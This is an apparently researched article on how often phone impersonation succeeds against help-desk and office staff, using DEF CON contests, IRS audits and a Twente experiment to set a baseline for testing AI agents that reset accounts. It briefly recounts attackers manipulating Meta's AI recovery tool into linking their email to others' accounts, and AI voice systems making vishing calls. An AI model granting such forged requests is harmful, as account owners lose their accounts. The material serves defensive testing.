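# How often phone impersonation works on corporate staff, and what baseline that gives for AI agents

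## Phone impersonation and how its success rate is calculated

Phone impersonation is a form of social engineering, the practice of getting past an organization's security by deceiving its people instead of attacking its software. A caller claims to be someone the listener has reason to help, such as a colleague, manager, technician or customer, and asks the listener to reveal or do something they would refuse a stranger. Security specialists call this vishing, short for voice phishing. Criminals use it to break into companies and take over accounts, while auditors, researchers and paid testers use it to find out how often staff comply.

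Published success rates for these calls vary widely. Much of the variation comes from differences in what testers asked for and which calls they counted, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

### Pretexts and targets

Vishing is the use of a phone call and a pretext to obtain information or an action. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, covers it in two entries of ATT&CK, its catalog of attackers' techniques. One entry covers calls that draw out sensitive information. The other, *Spearphishing Voice*, covers calls that manipulate someone into giving access to a system.

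A pretext is the false identity and story that a caller uses to justify a request. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson separated three parts of a call: the pretext, the request, and remarks that affect the listener's mood by building rapport or causing fear. This let them vary each part independently in 27 scripts, which callers tried on students at the University of California, Irvine.

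A caller who falsely says "I am from IT" forges a role. This is the simplest kind of forged claim of authority, a false statement that the speaker holds a role or permission that entitles them to what they ask for. When it works, it is because the listener believes that people in that role may make such requests, and the caller doesn't need to pose as anyone in particular. A caller who claims to be a particular customer forges an identity, which the company can check against its records. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) describes a well-known corporate example. The security department of the computer maker HP hired an outside investigator to find out who was leaking board conversations to the press, and the investigator got records from phone companies by posing as the board members and journalists under suspicion.

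The distinction matters because staff need different checks to catch each kind of lie. Asking for a date of birth on file does little to catch someone posing as a technician, and checking a staff directory does nothing to catch someone posing as a customer. An outsider who calls as a named employee tells both kinds of lie, because the name has to match a record and the claimed job entitles the caller to receive help.

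The success rate also depends on who answers the phone. Ordinary office employees mainly control their own passwords and work documents, and they only occasionally deal with unknown callers. Help-desk staff reset passwords and restore access for a company's own employees, while call-center staff take calls from customers and can change those customers' accounts. Both groups can hand over somebody else's account, and their normal work is granting requests from callers in trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *Your Service Desk Agents Can’t Out-Talk an AI*, by a writer who works for a security vendor, adds that help-desk staff often judge a caller's identity while under pressure to restore access quickly.

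In *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021), the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint council of US bank regulators, distinguishes customers, who use digital banking, from internal users such as employees and board members. It warns that attackers frequently deceive both call centers and help desks into resetting credentials. Its suggested checks include a one-time code sent to a device already on file, a call back to a known number, voice recognition and a video chat. Such checks make up a verification procedure, which staff must complete before granting a request.

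*Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, updated with foreign partners in July 2025, describes a criminal group whose members have phoned employees while posing as the help desk, and phoned help desks while posing as employees. National Law Review's *Call Center Attacks* describes callers who claim to be IT staff and phone the help desk or call center. A success rate measured for one combination of assumed role and target cannot simply be applied to another.

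### AI agents that reset accounts

Companies have begun to give call-center work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that can talk and also use tools to do things such as change an account. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram that could take actions such as resetting passwords for Facebook users. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Like call-center staff, an agent in that position gets requests to change an account from people it cannot see who claim to own it.

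An incident involving an AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram followed within weeks. It began on April 17, was discovered on May 31, and affected 20,225 people, according to the filing published by the Maine Attorney General (2026). SecurityWeek reported in *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* that attackers asked the chatbot to link their own email address to the account they wanted. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool itself worked as intended, but that because of a bug, separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account.

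The two accounts can both be true, and together they show why a test has to cover the whole verification procedure, not only the conversation. If other software was supposed to run the check and skipped it, a human clerk using the same system might have sent the same reset link. The incident also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has published how many requests the attackers made, and Meta describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, since rightful owners may have made some of the resets. Rates for AI agents have to come from controlled tests, which researchers have started to run.

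### What the caller obtains

The success rate depends on which outcomes count as a success. The possible outcomes can be ranked roughly by how much harm they do.

| Rung | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless company facts | The name of the catering firm |
| 2 | Personal data | A home address or a Social Security number |
| 3 | Hints that help defeat verification | Which details the help desk asks for before a reset |
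| 4 | A reversible action | A temporary hold on an account |
| 5 | A credential or account change | A new password, or login codes moved to another device |

Success at a low rung can help a caller reach a higher one. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider spreads its work over several calls. The callers learn what a password reset requires, then collect those details about a chosen employee from colleagues and help desks, and only then ask for the reset. A test that stops at rung 3 therefore reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that the last call would succeed.

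The success rate depends heavily on which outcome is measured, as the Irvine experiment shows. Students gave their email address in 33 of 44 calls (75%), their postal address in 17 of 33 (about 52%), and their Social Security number in 1 of 58 (1.7%). Harris and colleagues report an overall rate of 31%, which is an average over a mix of requests that the researchers chose. That rate would probably have been far higher if the callers had asked every student for an email address, and it would have been close to zero if they had asked only for Social Security numbers.

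The success rate also depended on the pretext. Callers who claimed to be from the registrar succeeded in 44% of calls, compared with 6% for those who claimed to be from the parking office. The researchers think the parking pretext did worse largely because many students had no car. No student gave a driver's license number in 17 calls, but only the parking pretext included that request, so this result is hard to compare with those for other information. In a regression that adjusted for pretext, the odds of obtaining a Social Security number were still about one hundredth of the odds of obtaining an email address.

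The same set of calls can give different success rates depending on what counts as success. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) reports a test on 50 bank employees, in which 16 gave a caller both the user name and password for their e-banking account, 8 gave only the user name, and 26 gave nothing. The success rate is 32% if success means full credentials and 48% if it means any part of them. Well-known results are hard to compare for the same reason. The calling contests at the DEF CON hacker convention award points mostly for minor disclosures, while auditors who phoned staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, asked them to change a password.

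### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a tester runs a campaign (a series of attempts by one attacker against one organization) at each of ten companies. The tester dials 200 numbers in total, and 120 people answer. The tester gets as far as making the forged request in 80 of those conversations, and 24 people grant it. At least one person grants it at 8 of the 10 companies. These numbers are invented, but each of the following rates describes them correctly.

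| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialed | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Calls answered | 24 of 120 | 20% |
| Requests made | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| Companies | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The 12% depends both on how people judge the request and on how often they leave the phone unanswered. It helps someone estimate what a list of phone numbers is worth to a criminal. The 30% describes what people do when they face the request, so it is the natural figure to compare with an AI agent that answers every conversation. An attempt here means one call or conversation in which the caller makes the forged request, so the invented test contains 80 attempts.

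The 40 answered calls that never reached a request are hard to classify. Some of those people were probably the wrong person or too busy to talk, but others may have hung up because they were suspicious, which is a successful defense. Leaving out the suspicious hang-ups makes staff look more gullible than they were. Harris and colleagues counted a hang-up before the request as a failure for the caller, and excluded only the 48 of 234 enrolled students who never picked up. Their 58 successes are 31% of the 186 calls that connected and 25% of everyone who enrolled. The 31% is therefore calculated more like the 20% in the table than the 30%. If testers report early hang-ups separately, readers can calculate the rate with or without them. Tests of AI agents should likewise report separately how often an agent breaks off a suspicious conversation.

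The company-level rate depends heavily on how many requests each company receives. If each request had a 30% chance of success regardless of the others, at least one would succeed at 30% of companies that received one request, 51% of those that received two, and 94% of those that received eight (one minus 0.7 to the eighth power). An 80% rate for campaigns is therefore impossible to interpret without the number of attempts in each. The rate still matters to a company's defenders, because one reset may be all an intruder needs and attackers do keep trying. TechRadar's *Identity is the new battleground* reports cases in which the same attacker phones repeatedly, changing voice or identity each time.

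### False acceptance and false refusal

The false acceptance rate is the share of forged requests that staff or an agent grant. In the invented test it is 24 of 80, or 30%. The false refusal rate is the share of genuine requests that they refuse. Neither the invented test nor the Irvine experiment can measure it, because every caller in both was an impostor.

A help desk could reduce its false acceptance rate to zero by refusing everybody, but it would then be of no use to the company, so the false refusal rate is needed too. Suppose the staff in the invented test also handled 400 genuine requests and refused 20 of them. Their false refusal rate would be 5%, calculated on the 400 genuine requests rather than all 480. On a help desk with 2,000 genuine resets a month, the same rate would shut out 100 employees, even if no impostor called that month.

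Stricter checks usually stop more impersonators but also turn away more genuine employees. For example, calling back the number on file stops an outsider who has no access to that phone, but it also stops an employee who is calling because they lost it. Testers also need a rule for counting callers whom staff send on to a stronger check. If a genuine caller passes that check and gets what they asked for, the delay is a drawback but not a refusal.

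### How precise a rate is

Eighty attempts are a sample, and another eighty would not produce exactly 24 successes. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a proportion such as 24 of 80, a good choice is the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

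where p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.30 and n = 80, the center comes out at 0.309 and the distance to each end at 0.099. The interval runs from about 21% to 41%.

Most introductory textbooks use the Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). For 24 of 80 it gives 20% to 40%, close to the Wilson interval, but it is unreliable in small samples and near 0% or 100%. For the 8 companies out of 10 it gives 55% to 105%, whereas the Wilson interval gives 49% to 94%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found the Wald interval erratic even in conditions usually considered safe for it. For small samples they recommended the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative.

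Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, but calls to the same company are not. Its employees share training and written rules, the first person to become suspicious may warn the rest, and a caller can use what they learn from one call in the next. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per company and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a company are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes at different companies) to 1 (identical). With eight attempts per company and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4, so the 80 attempts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 17% to 47%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a pooled total, which is a good reason to publish results company by company.

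When no attempt succeeds, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point and suggests certainty, so another method is needed. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives 3/n as the upper 95% limit when an event never occurs in n trials. This is the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Eighty attempts without a success are thus compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.8%, and supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes around 300 attempts without a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, limits the rule to samples larger than 30. The sample of 17 Irvine students, none of whom disclosed their driver's license number, is too small for the rule, but the Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 18%.

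### What to state with any rate

A quoted success rate should come with the outcome it counts, its denominator, and how the tester observed the outcome. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) gives a success rate of 6.6% for vishing, against 48.3% for phishing by email. Its participants appear to have answered "yes" or "no" to prepared examples. If so, the 6.6% is the share of answers in which people went along with an example, with no live caller pressing them, and it is not comparable to the bank's 32%.

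Success also depends on the caller's skill and prior knowledge. The Irvine callers read from fixed scripts, knew each student's name and called from a real campus number. In the bank test, the callers were colleagues of the people they deceived. Scattered Spider's members prepare using social media, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases, so neither test is much evidence of how staff would fare against them.

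The target's instructions can affect the success rate as much as the caller does. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI voice system called four waves of participants, each given more explicit instructions than the last to protect sensitive information. The odds of success fell by nearly half from one wave to the next, but never reached zero. The Irvine students knew from the start that they would receive a scam call within three months, a warning that ordinary staff do not get.

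The date of the calls should also be reported, since training, verification procedures and voice-cloning tools all change. Harris and colleagues report nearly everything else a reader could want, but not the year of their calls. A usable statement for the invented test would be: "In March 2026, experienced callers who had only public information phoned help desks at ten companies, where written rules required staff to call back. The help desks granted 24 of 80 forged requests for a password reset (30%; 95% interval 21% to 41%, before any correction for clustering)."

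## What social-engineering competitions at DEF CON record

The best-known public tests of phone impersonation took place at DEF CON, in the Social Engineering Capture the Flag contest. Contestants sat in a soundproof booth in front of an audience and phoned employees of large companies to see what they would disclose. A "flag" was one item on the organizers' list of information to obtain. DEF CON had held such contests before 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor, but the detailed records start that year, when the security consultant Christopher Hadnagy took over.

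Hadnagy's organization, Social-Engineer, published reports covering 566 calls from the 2010, 2014, 2015 and 2016 contests. Few other tests have reached as many employees of large companies without warning them first. However, the organizers kept score in points, which nobody can convert into the share of requests that employees granted.

### How the contest worked

Each contestant received one company to research and then call. The companies did not know they were targets. In later years the organizers invited companies to volunteer, but none did. Contestants had two weeks (three from 2014) to gather public information about their company and could not contact it during that time. At the convention, each had a slot, usually 25 minutes, to make as many calls as they liked.

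Harder flags earned more points. In 2016, contestants on a call earned 4 points for learning whether the company blocked any websites and 26, the most for any flag, for getting an employee to open a web address they supplied. Contestants could also collect most flags during their research, for half the points.

The organizers banned attempts to get passwords, credit card numbers or Social Security numbers, and left out companies in sensitive fields such as government, education and finance. Dark Reading's *Social Engineers Successfully Gather Info* reported that callers in the first contest also could not pose as police or a government agency, or make an employee feel at risk. The judges enforced the ban on threats in 2016, when they interrupted a contestant whose story had frightened an employee and had the contestant call back to put things right.

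These rules made the contestants weaker than many real attackers, who can threaten people and prepare for months. Many contestants had also never made such a call. But they asked for things that employees see little reason to guard. Most flags rank lowest on the previous section's scale of outcomes. None involved a password reset or an account change, so the contests provide no evidence on the requests that matter most at a help desk.

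The scores are also impossible to check. Nevada law requires both parties to consent to a recording, so the organizers allowed no recordings and judges scored the calls live. Nobody can now count how often contestants asked for something and how often employees refused.

### The 2016 contest

Social-Engineer's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016) describes a contest that targeted companies that sell or provide information security. The organizers chose 14 competitors from more than 150 applicants and randomly assigned each to one of 14 companies. All competitors could falsify the phone number that employees saw when they called. They completed 160 calls, which earned 4,352 points, and their research reports earned another 1,698.

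The companies gave up every applicable flag at least once. That count includes flags found through online research, so callers did not necessarily get every one by phone. The most common flag was how long an employee had worked for the company, followed by whether the site had a cafeteria and then the employee's schedule. The cafeteria flag was the most common in 2012, and the organizers' summary of the 2013 contest, published by Rapid7 (2013), also lists it.

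Several companies went untested on the phone because nobody answered. This undermines the organizers' published ranking of companies, in which a lower score meant a better performance. A company whose employees didn't answer got no call points, so it appeared to resist impostors well. The ranking also included points from online research, which don't measure how staff handle calls. Social-Engineer itself cautioned that a higher score did not necessarily mean a company was less secure than another.

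Social-Engineer's *DEF CON 25 & DerbyCon 7 SECTF 2018 Report* covers the 2017 season, when the contest also ran at a second conference, DerbyCon.

### Why the points give no success rate

The 160 calls earned 4,352 points, an average of 27.2 per call, but this average doesn't show what a typical call achieved. A caller could earn about that many points by persuading one employee to open the web address, which might have let an attacker into the company's network. A caller could also earn 26 points through small talk, if an employee mentioned how long they had worked there (6 points), their schedule (6), the cafeteria (8) and the company that delivers packages (6).

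The average also doesn't show how many calls produced any points. The 30 flags on the 2016 list were worth 276 points in total on a call. Sixteen employees who gave up everything would have produced slightly more than the 4,352 points, and so would 160 employees who gave up four or five small facts each. The same total could therefore come from 10% of the calls or from all of them. The share could even be below 10%, because a caller who was transferred to a colleague could score the same flags again within one call. Three employees who opened the web address earned the contestant 78 points.

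Contestants also chose which flags to ask for, and Social-Engineer noted that they did not request all flags equally often. A flag may therefore appear rarely in the results because employees protected it or because few callers asked for it. Calculating its success rate would require a count of requests.

Comparing years does not help. *The DEF CON 22 Social-Engineer Capture The Flag Report* (Fincher and Hadnagy, 2014) and *The DEF CON 23 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report* (Fincher and Hadnagy, 2015) list the same totals for the two preceding contests.

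| Year | Target companies | Calls | Points on calls | Points per call | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 retailers | 121 | 5,306 | 43.9 | Callers in pairs, 30 minutes, real caller ID |
| 2015 | 14 telecom companies | 150 | 6,772 | 45.1 | Single callers, 25 minutes, false caller ID decided by coin toss |
| 2016 | 14 security companies | 160 | 4,352 | 27.2 | Single callers, 25 minutes, false caller ID for all |

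Points per call fell by 40% between 2015 and 2016. The organizers suggested that some competitors had trouble reaching anyone, so the drop may not mean that the security companies had better-trained staff. The callers also changed. In 2015, four contestants failed to appear, and the organizers drew two replacements from the audience. Social-Engineer wrote that "statistical analysis is not appropriate" for comparisons with earlier years.

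The organizers of the 2010 contest counted refusals, which gives a measure other than points but not a success rate. *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results Defcon 18* (Hadnagy, Aharoni and O'Gorman, 2010) reports 135 calls and 11 employees who resisted, or 8% of the calls, even though the organizers counted resistance generously. The other 92% cannot all be counted as successes, because they include calls on which the employee was away from the phone or did not know the answer.

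### The web address that employees opened

Hadnagy and colleagues reported that 87% of the organizations targeted in the early contests opened the web address. The contest had 15 target companies, so this corresponds to 13 of them. A company counted if even one employee opened the address, so 87% is not the success rate per employee or per call.

Dark Reading reported that everyone whom callers asked to visit a web address in 2010 did so. Callers therefore probably never asked anyone at the remaining two companies, one of which is likely the company that gave up no flags. *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results Defcon 19* (Hadnagy and O'Gorman, 2011) reports that every employee asked in 2011 also tried to open the page, although filtering software blocked a couple of them. One woman told the caller that she was not allowed to visit the link and then tried it anyway.

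In 2012, as before, everyone whom a caller asked complied, but only 6 of the 20 contestants (30%) obtained this flag, according to the results table in Hadnagy and Maxwell (2012), *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results Defcon 20*. The difference between 87% and 30% therefore mainly reflects how many contestants got as far as asking, rather than how employees responded.

A rate of 100% among those asked is not a fair baseline either. Hadnagy told Dark Reading (*Major Companies 'Fail' Social Engineering Test*) that callers captured this flag after establishing rapport with the employee. Anyone who had become suspicious or impatient by then was unlikely to hear the request. Those who did hear it had already shown they were willing to help, so they probably complied more readily than employees in general would have.

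### Shop staff and call-center staff

From the 2011 contest, Hadnagy and O'Gorman also concluded that retail staff were more cautious than call center and customer support staff. They suggested that the reason might be that companies invest less in security training for support jobs, where turnover is high. As part of their evidence, they compared two phone companies. AT&T staff resisted their caller several times, while Verizon staff gave up far more information.

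The AT&T contestant phoned shops, while the Verizon contestant phoned support lines. This fits the finding about retail, but it means the result cannot show which company was better protected. Each company also had only one caller, so an unusually good contestant would have made the company, and perhaps its whole industry, look weak. Hadnagy told Dark Reading that another caller on another day might not have had the same success with Oracle, one of the worst performers.

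A year later, Hadnagy and Maxwell found the opposite. Retail did worst of the five industries, though Walmart and Target were again among the companies called. Oil companies did best, giving up only five points across three calling slots. Each year's contest included only two retailers, so neither ranking is good evidence about retail staff. The contests do not justify setting a stricter or looser human baseline for call centers than for shops.

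Scores in the 2012 contest depended heavily on the caller. One contestant, posing as a fellow employee, captured every flag on the list. The organizers assigned one man and one woman to each of ten companies, and the men scored a total of 2,329.5 points and the women 1,675. Two of the 20 slots went unused, so the comparison isn't exact, and ten people of each sex are too few to support a claim about men and women. But the 39% difference between the two groups of callers is large enough to hide a real difference between two groups of employees.

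The 18 "completed calls" in that contest appear to be contestants' slots, each of which could contain several calls, so dividing that year's points by 18 would not give a figure comparable with 27.2.

### What a prepared caller with several tries obtains

In 2010 contestants captured at least one flag at 14 of 15 companies, and in 2011 at all 14. These campaign-level rates of 93% and 100% have 95% Wilson intervals of 70% to 99% and 78% to 100%. The organizers did not choose the companies at random, so the intervals describe only the uncertainty due to small numbers. Still, a caller who had done some research and could keep dialing usually got some information from a large American company in those years.

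That result depends on contestants having several tries at each company. In 2010, they made nine calls per company on average. If each call independently had a 26% chance of producing a flag, 93% of companies would give up at least one (1 − 0.74⁹ ≈ 0.93). The true rate per call may have been higher, but the company-level result was possible even if most employees didn't comply.

The 93% figure also does not apply to more serious requests. It is the chance of learning at least one minor fact in nine calls, so it is not a suitable baseline for an AI agent that receives a single forged request to reset a password. To use it, a tester would have to give attackers a similar number of tries against the agent and count similarly harmless disclosures.

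### How employees refused

Some employees stopped the caller, and the audience applauded them. In 2010 one said the questions sounded "fishy" and ended the call. In 2011 a shop employee told a contestant posing as a colleague that he should ask his own store's manager, and she eventually hung up, according to Hadnagy's account in Dark Reading. Hadnagy and O'Gorman, however, wrote that none of the employees who resisted that year simply hung up. Perhaps they did not count a hang-up that followed an argument, but this can't be confirmed without recordings.

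Employees who refused in 2016 did more checking. One looked for the caller in the staff directory and disclosed nothing when the name wasn't there. Another looked up the caller's supposed company, found it was fake, and refused to continue. A third insisted that survey requests go to a manager. At one company, someone sent all staff a bulletin warning that the firm was under attack from DEF CON, which protected colleagues the contestant had not yet called.

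Simple checks often worked in 2010 as well. Some calls ended when employees asked for an employee number, a zip code or an email address, because inexperienced contestants had no answer ready. But more experienced contestants talked their way past such questions or ignored them. Employees very rarely asked twice, but a check protects the company only if they refuse to go on without an answer.

Hadnagy and colleagues found that when employees resisted, contestants got past the resistance in every case by calling back and reaching someone else. One organization resisted on three consecutive calls before the next employee supplied the answers. After the shop employee in 2011 hung up, the contestant called the same number again, reached one of her colleagues, and got what he wanted.

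Many calls failed for reasons unrelated to suspicion. In 2010, the biggest obstacle after reaching an employee was that the employee did not know the answer. Other employees were too busy, which is why callers captured no flags from one company, the only one where that happened. Michele Fincher, who helped run the contest, said in Dark Reading's *Social Engineers Pwn The 'Human Network' In Major Firms* that companies that did well did so by accident or out of ignorance.

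An AI agent connected to company records may have an answer that a clerk lacks, and it is never too busy to reply. If testers count a clerk's "I don't know" as a successful defense, the human baseline includes a protection that the agent may not have. Testers should record ignorance, lack of time and deliberate refusal separately.

### AI callers in later contests

A separate group, the Social Engineering Community, has run the calling contest at DEF CON since 2022. It staged a match between people and an AI caller in 2024 and a contest among AI callers in 2025. Because AI made calls in both events, they provide different evidence from contests in which people try to manipulate AI agents.

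A match like this can suggest whether software is as persuasive on the phone as a skilled person, which affects how hard a test of employees should be. It cannot show how often an AI agent accepts a forged claim of authority. A single match is also weak evidence for comparing callers because, as Hadnagy said about Oracle, the result depends on who happens to answer. To separate the caller's ability from luck, organizers would have to give both kinds of caller the same companies and objectives, let them make many calls, and publish how many requests each made and how many employees granted them.

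## Tests of employees with a known number of calls

Some testers have avoided the counting problem of the DEF CON contests by recording how many employees they contacted and making the same request to each one. US government auditors did this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2001, 2004 and 2007. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested 48 of the university's staff this way, and a team working at Arizona State University used an automatic dialer to call 3,000 work phones. The share of people who complied ranged from 71% in the first IRS test to 0.3% in the least successful version of the Arizona calls.

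The most recent of these calls were made in 2017, so none of them tested a cloned voice or the verification procedures companies use today. They are still worth studying closely because readers can recalculate the rates and see some of the reasons they differ.

### The IRS password tests

In tests by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, callers posed as the IRS help desk. They said they were correcting a network problem and asked employees to change their password to one the caller suggested. In 2004 and 2007 they also asked for the username. Anyone who has both can log in as that employee, so these requests belong at the top of the scale of outcomes in the first section.

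| Date | Employees called | Complied | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 100 | 71 | 71% | 61% to 79% |
| December 2004 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 26% to 45% |
| 2007 | 102 | 61 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

The first two counts come from TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2007) gives 102 calls and a rounded 60% for the third test. The exact count of 61 comes from the Senate Finance Committee's press memo *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, which also names the full audit, *Employees Continue To Be Susceptible To Social Engineering Attempts That Could Be Used By Hackers*.

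TIGTA does not mention unanswered calls, so it presumably counted only the people its callers reached. If so, each rate is a false acceptance rate per request made.

The 2004 interval lies entirely below the other two, so chance is unlikely to explain either the fall or the later rise. The 11-point gap between 2001 and 2007 could more easily be due to chance, since two samples of this size would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

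The Senate Finance Committee applied the 60% to the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors and concluded that almost 60,000 were susceptible. With sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere from about 50,000 to 69,000. The calculation also assumes that the 102 people represented the whole agency. In 2004, at least, TIGTA chose its 100 employees by judgment rather than at random, partly so that callers could finish within a day or two.

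The auditors chose the 2004 sample from 68,083 employees with network access, and left out everyone in the IRS's technology and security organizations. The result therefore describes how ordinary office staff respond to a caller posing as the help desk. It does not show how help desk staff would respond to a caller posing as an employee, which is the closest comparison for an AI agent that resets accounts.

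### Why IRS employees complied

IRS rules clearly prohibited what the callers asked employees to do. According to TIGTA, employees were not allowed to reveal their password to anyone, regardless of position, or to accept a new one unless it arrived in a sealed envelope. They had to acknowledge these rules before getting access to a system and again every year.

Some of the 35 people who complied in 2004 said they did not know the rules or had never heard of social engineering. Others wanted to help once they heard the help desk was calling, or were having network problems that made the story plausible. After the auditors revealed the test, some admitted they had known not to share a password but had done it anyway. More training about the rule would have done little for that last group.

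For the 2007 test, Accounting Today's *IRS Security Still Lax* reports that 21 employees found the scenario legitimate and believable, 10 thought that changing a password was less serious than giving one out, and 7 had had computer problems before the call. If nobody gave two reasons, these cover 38 of the 61 who complied. The second reason reveals a gap in how people understand password rules. The caller already knows the password they chose, but an employee who types it in doesn't feel that they have told anyone anything.

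Several employees in 2004 tried to check the caller's identity. Some looked for the caller's name, which was fictitious, in the agency's address book, didn't find it, and changed their password anyway. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. The managers had no better evidence of the caller's identity than the employees did, so their approval didn't verify it. TIGTA listed both groups among those who complied. A test of AI agents should likewise count a forged request as granted if a supervisor, human or automated, approved it on the caller's word.

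In 2007, according to TIGTA, only 8 of the 102 employees notified its investigators about the call (8%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15%). Forty-one employees had refused the request, so at least 33 refused without notifying the investigators. This protected their own accounts but left colleagues exposed to the next call. FCW's *IRS employees fall for faux password scam* (2007) notes that the IRS cannot investigate attempts or limit their effects when staff do not report them. Reporting is therefore worth measuring separately from refusal, particularly since a company can set up an AI agent to log every request it refuses.

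In the 2004 test, employees contacted the supervising auditor and the IRS's incident center to ask whether the calls were genuine, some of them while calls were still going out. TIGTA does not say how many. A longer test would have given employees more time to warn colleagues, so the later calls would have tested a workforce that was already alert.

### Whether training lowered the IRS rate

TIGTA described the drop from 71 to 35 as an improvement of about 50%. It credited the IRS with considerable efforts to publicize its password rules, including an annual Computer Security Awareness Week. In 2004 that week ran from November 29 to December 3. The test calls took place that December, so employees received them within four weeks of a campaign about the rule that the callers wanted them to break.

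After the test, the IRS sent all staff an alert within two days and fuller information a week after the calls ended, and it added social engineering to its compulsory annual training. Its chief security officer, Dan Galik, said in Computerwoche's *Beyond posters* that the agency had also tried new methods, including a quiz game modelled on the television show *Jeopardy!*. In 2007, 60% of the employees called still changed their passwords. InformationWeek's *Easily Tricked, IRS Employees Fail Password Audit* reports that the auditors concluded employees either did not fully understand the rules or did not give enough priority to protecting taxpayers' data.

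One possible explanation for all three results is that employees got the 2004 calls while the awareness week was still fresh in their minds. The published accounts don't establish this, because they don't include the exact dates of those calls or show whether the calls in the other years also followed a campaign. The tests also reached different employees, a contractor helped with the 2001 test, and some callers may have been more convincing than others. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers have to give it to some employees and withhold it from others at the same time.

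### The Twente experiment on warnings

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) reported an experiment at the University of Twente. Four bachelor's students phoned 48 academic staff in one building, from doctoral candidates to associate professors. The students followed a fixed script in which they told each person that their computer was sending out spam, then asked them to enter their employee number on an unfamiliar website and download and run a program. Such a program could give an attacker as much access as a password would.

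A third of the potential participants had received a warning two weeks before the calls, and another third one week before. The warning was an emailed leaflet about how scammers work and how to respond, plus a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents. All the calls took place on one Monday. The researchers included only people who answered, so the denominator is again the number of requests made.

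| Warning | Employees | Complied | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None recalled | 26 | 12 | 46% | 29% to 65% |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 | 9% | 2% to 38% |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 | 55% | 28% to 79% |
| All staff | 48 | 19 | 40% | 27% to 54% |

Bullée and colleagues concluded that such warnings reduce vulnerability only in the short term. Their results suggest this, but the groups were too small to confirm it. Both the drop in compliance after one week and the rebound after two weeks were statistically significant in their chi-squared test (p = 0.031 and 0.022), but that test is unreliable with groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives p-values of about 0.06 for both, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A study would need about 66 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in compliance from 46% to 23%.

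The way the researchers formed the groups also weakens the comparison. They randomly chose which departments to warn, but afterward counted anyone who could not recall the materials as unwarned. They had planned to warn two thirds of the wider pool, which would be 32 of these 48 employees, but the table lists only 22 as warned. Some of the 26 "unwarned" staff had therefore probably received the leaflet and forgotten it.

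This sorting could bias the result in either direction. People who remember a security leaflet may already be more careful, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. If a forgotten leaflet still made people a little more cautious, the unwarned rate would be too low and the warning would look less effective than it was.

All the employees in the two-week group remembered the warning, but more than half still ran the program, so forgetting the leaflet can't explain why its effect faded. Bullée and colleagues suggest that staff may have thought the advice applied to more gullible people, or may not have thought of a general leaflet during a specific call. Either explanation would be a reason to train staff on the specific requests their help desk will never make.

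Later summaries from the university give different figures, with 40% of employees complying without a warning and 17% with one. The 40% may be the rate for all 48 employees, 19 of whom complied (39.58%). No combination of the published groups gives 17%. The two figures also can't come from dividing the same 48 people into warned and unwarned groups, because almost everyone would have to be unwarned for the overall rate to be 39.58%. The summaries may leave out the staff warned two weeks earlier or include other calls. Until the counts behind them are published, 12 of 26 is the better figure to quote for unwarned staff.

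The experiment found no significant difference among the four callers, but this is weak evidence that the caller doesn't matter, because each made only about 12 calls and all read the same script. There were also large differences between callers at DEF CON.

A human baseline should record how long before the test employees last received a warning. An AI agent usually has its rules in its instructions during every conversation, so employees who have just reread the rules are the fairer comparison for judgment alone. Employees who were last trained months ago better represent the staff an agent would replace. The experiment with an AI caller described in the first section also suggests that explicit instructions help, but its participants were following instructions researchers gave them for the study, while people at work have many other things on their minds.

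### The office that a caller claims to represent

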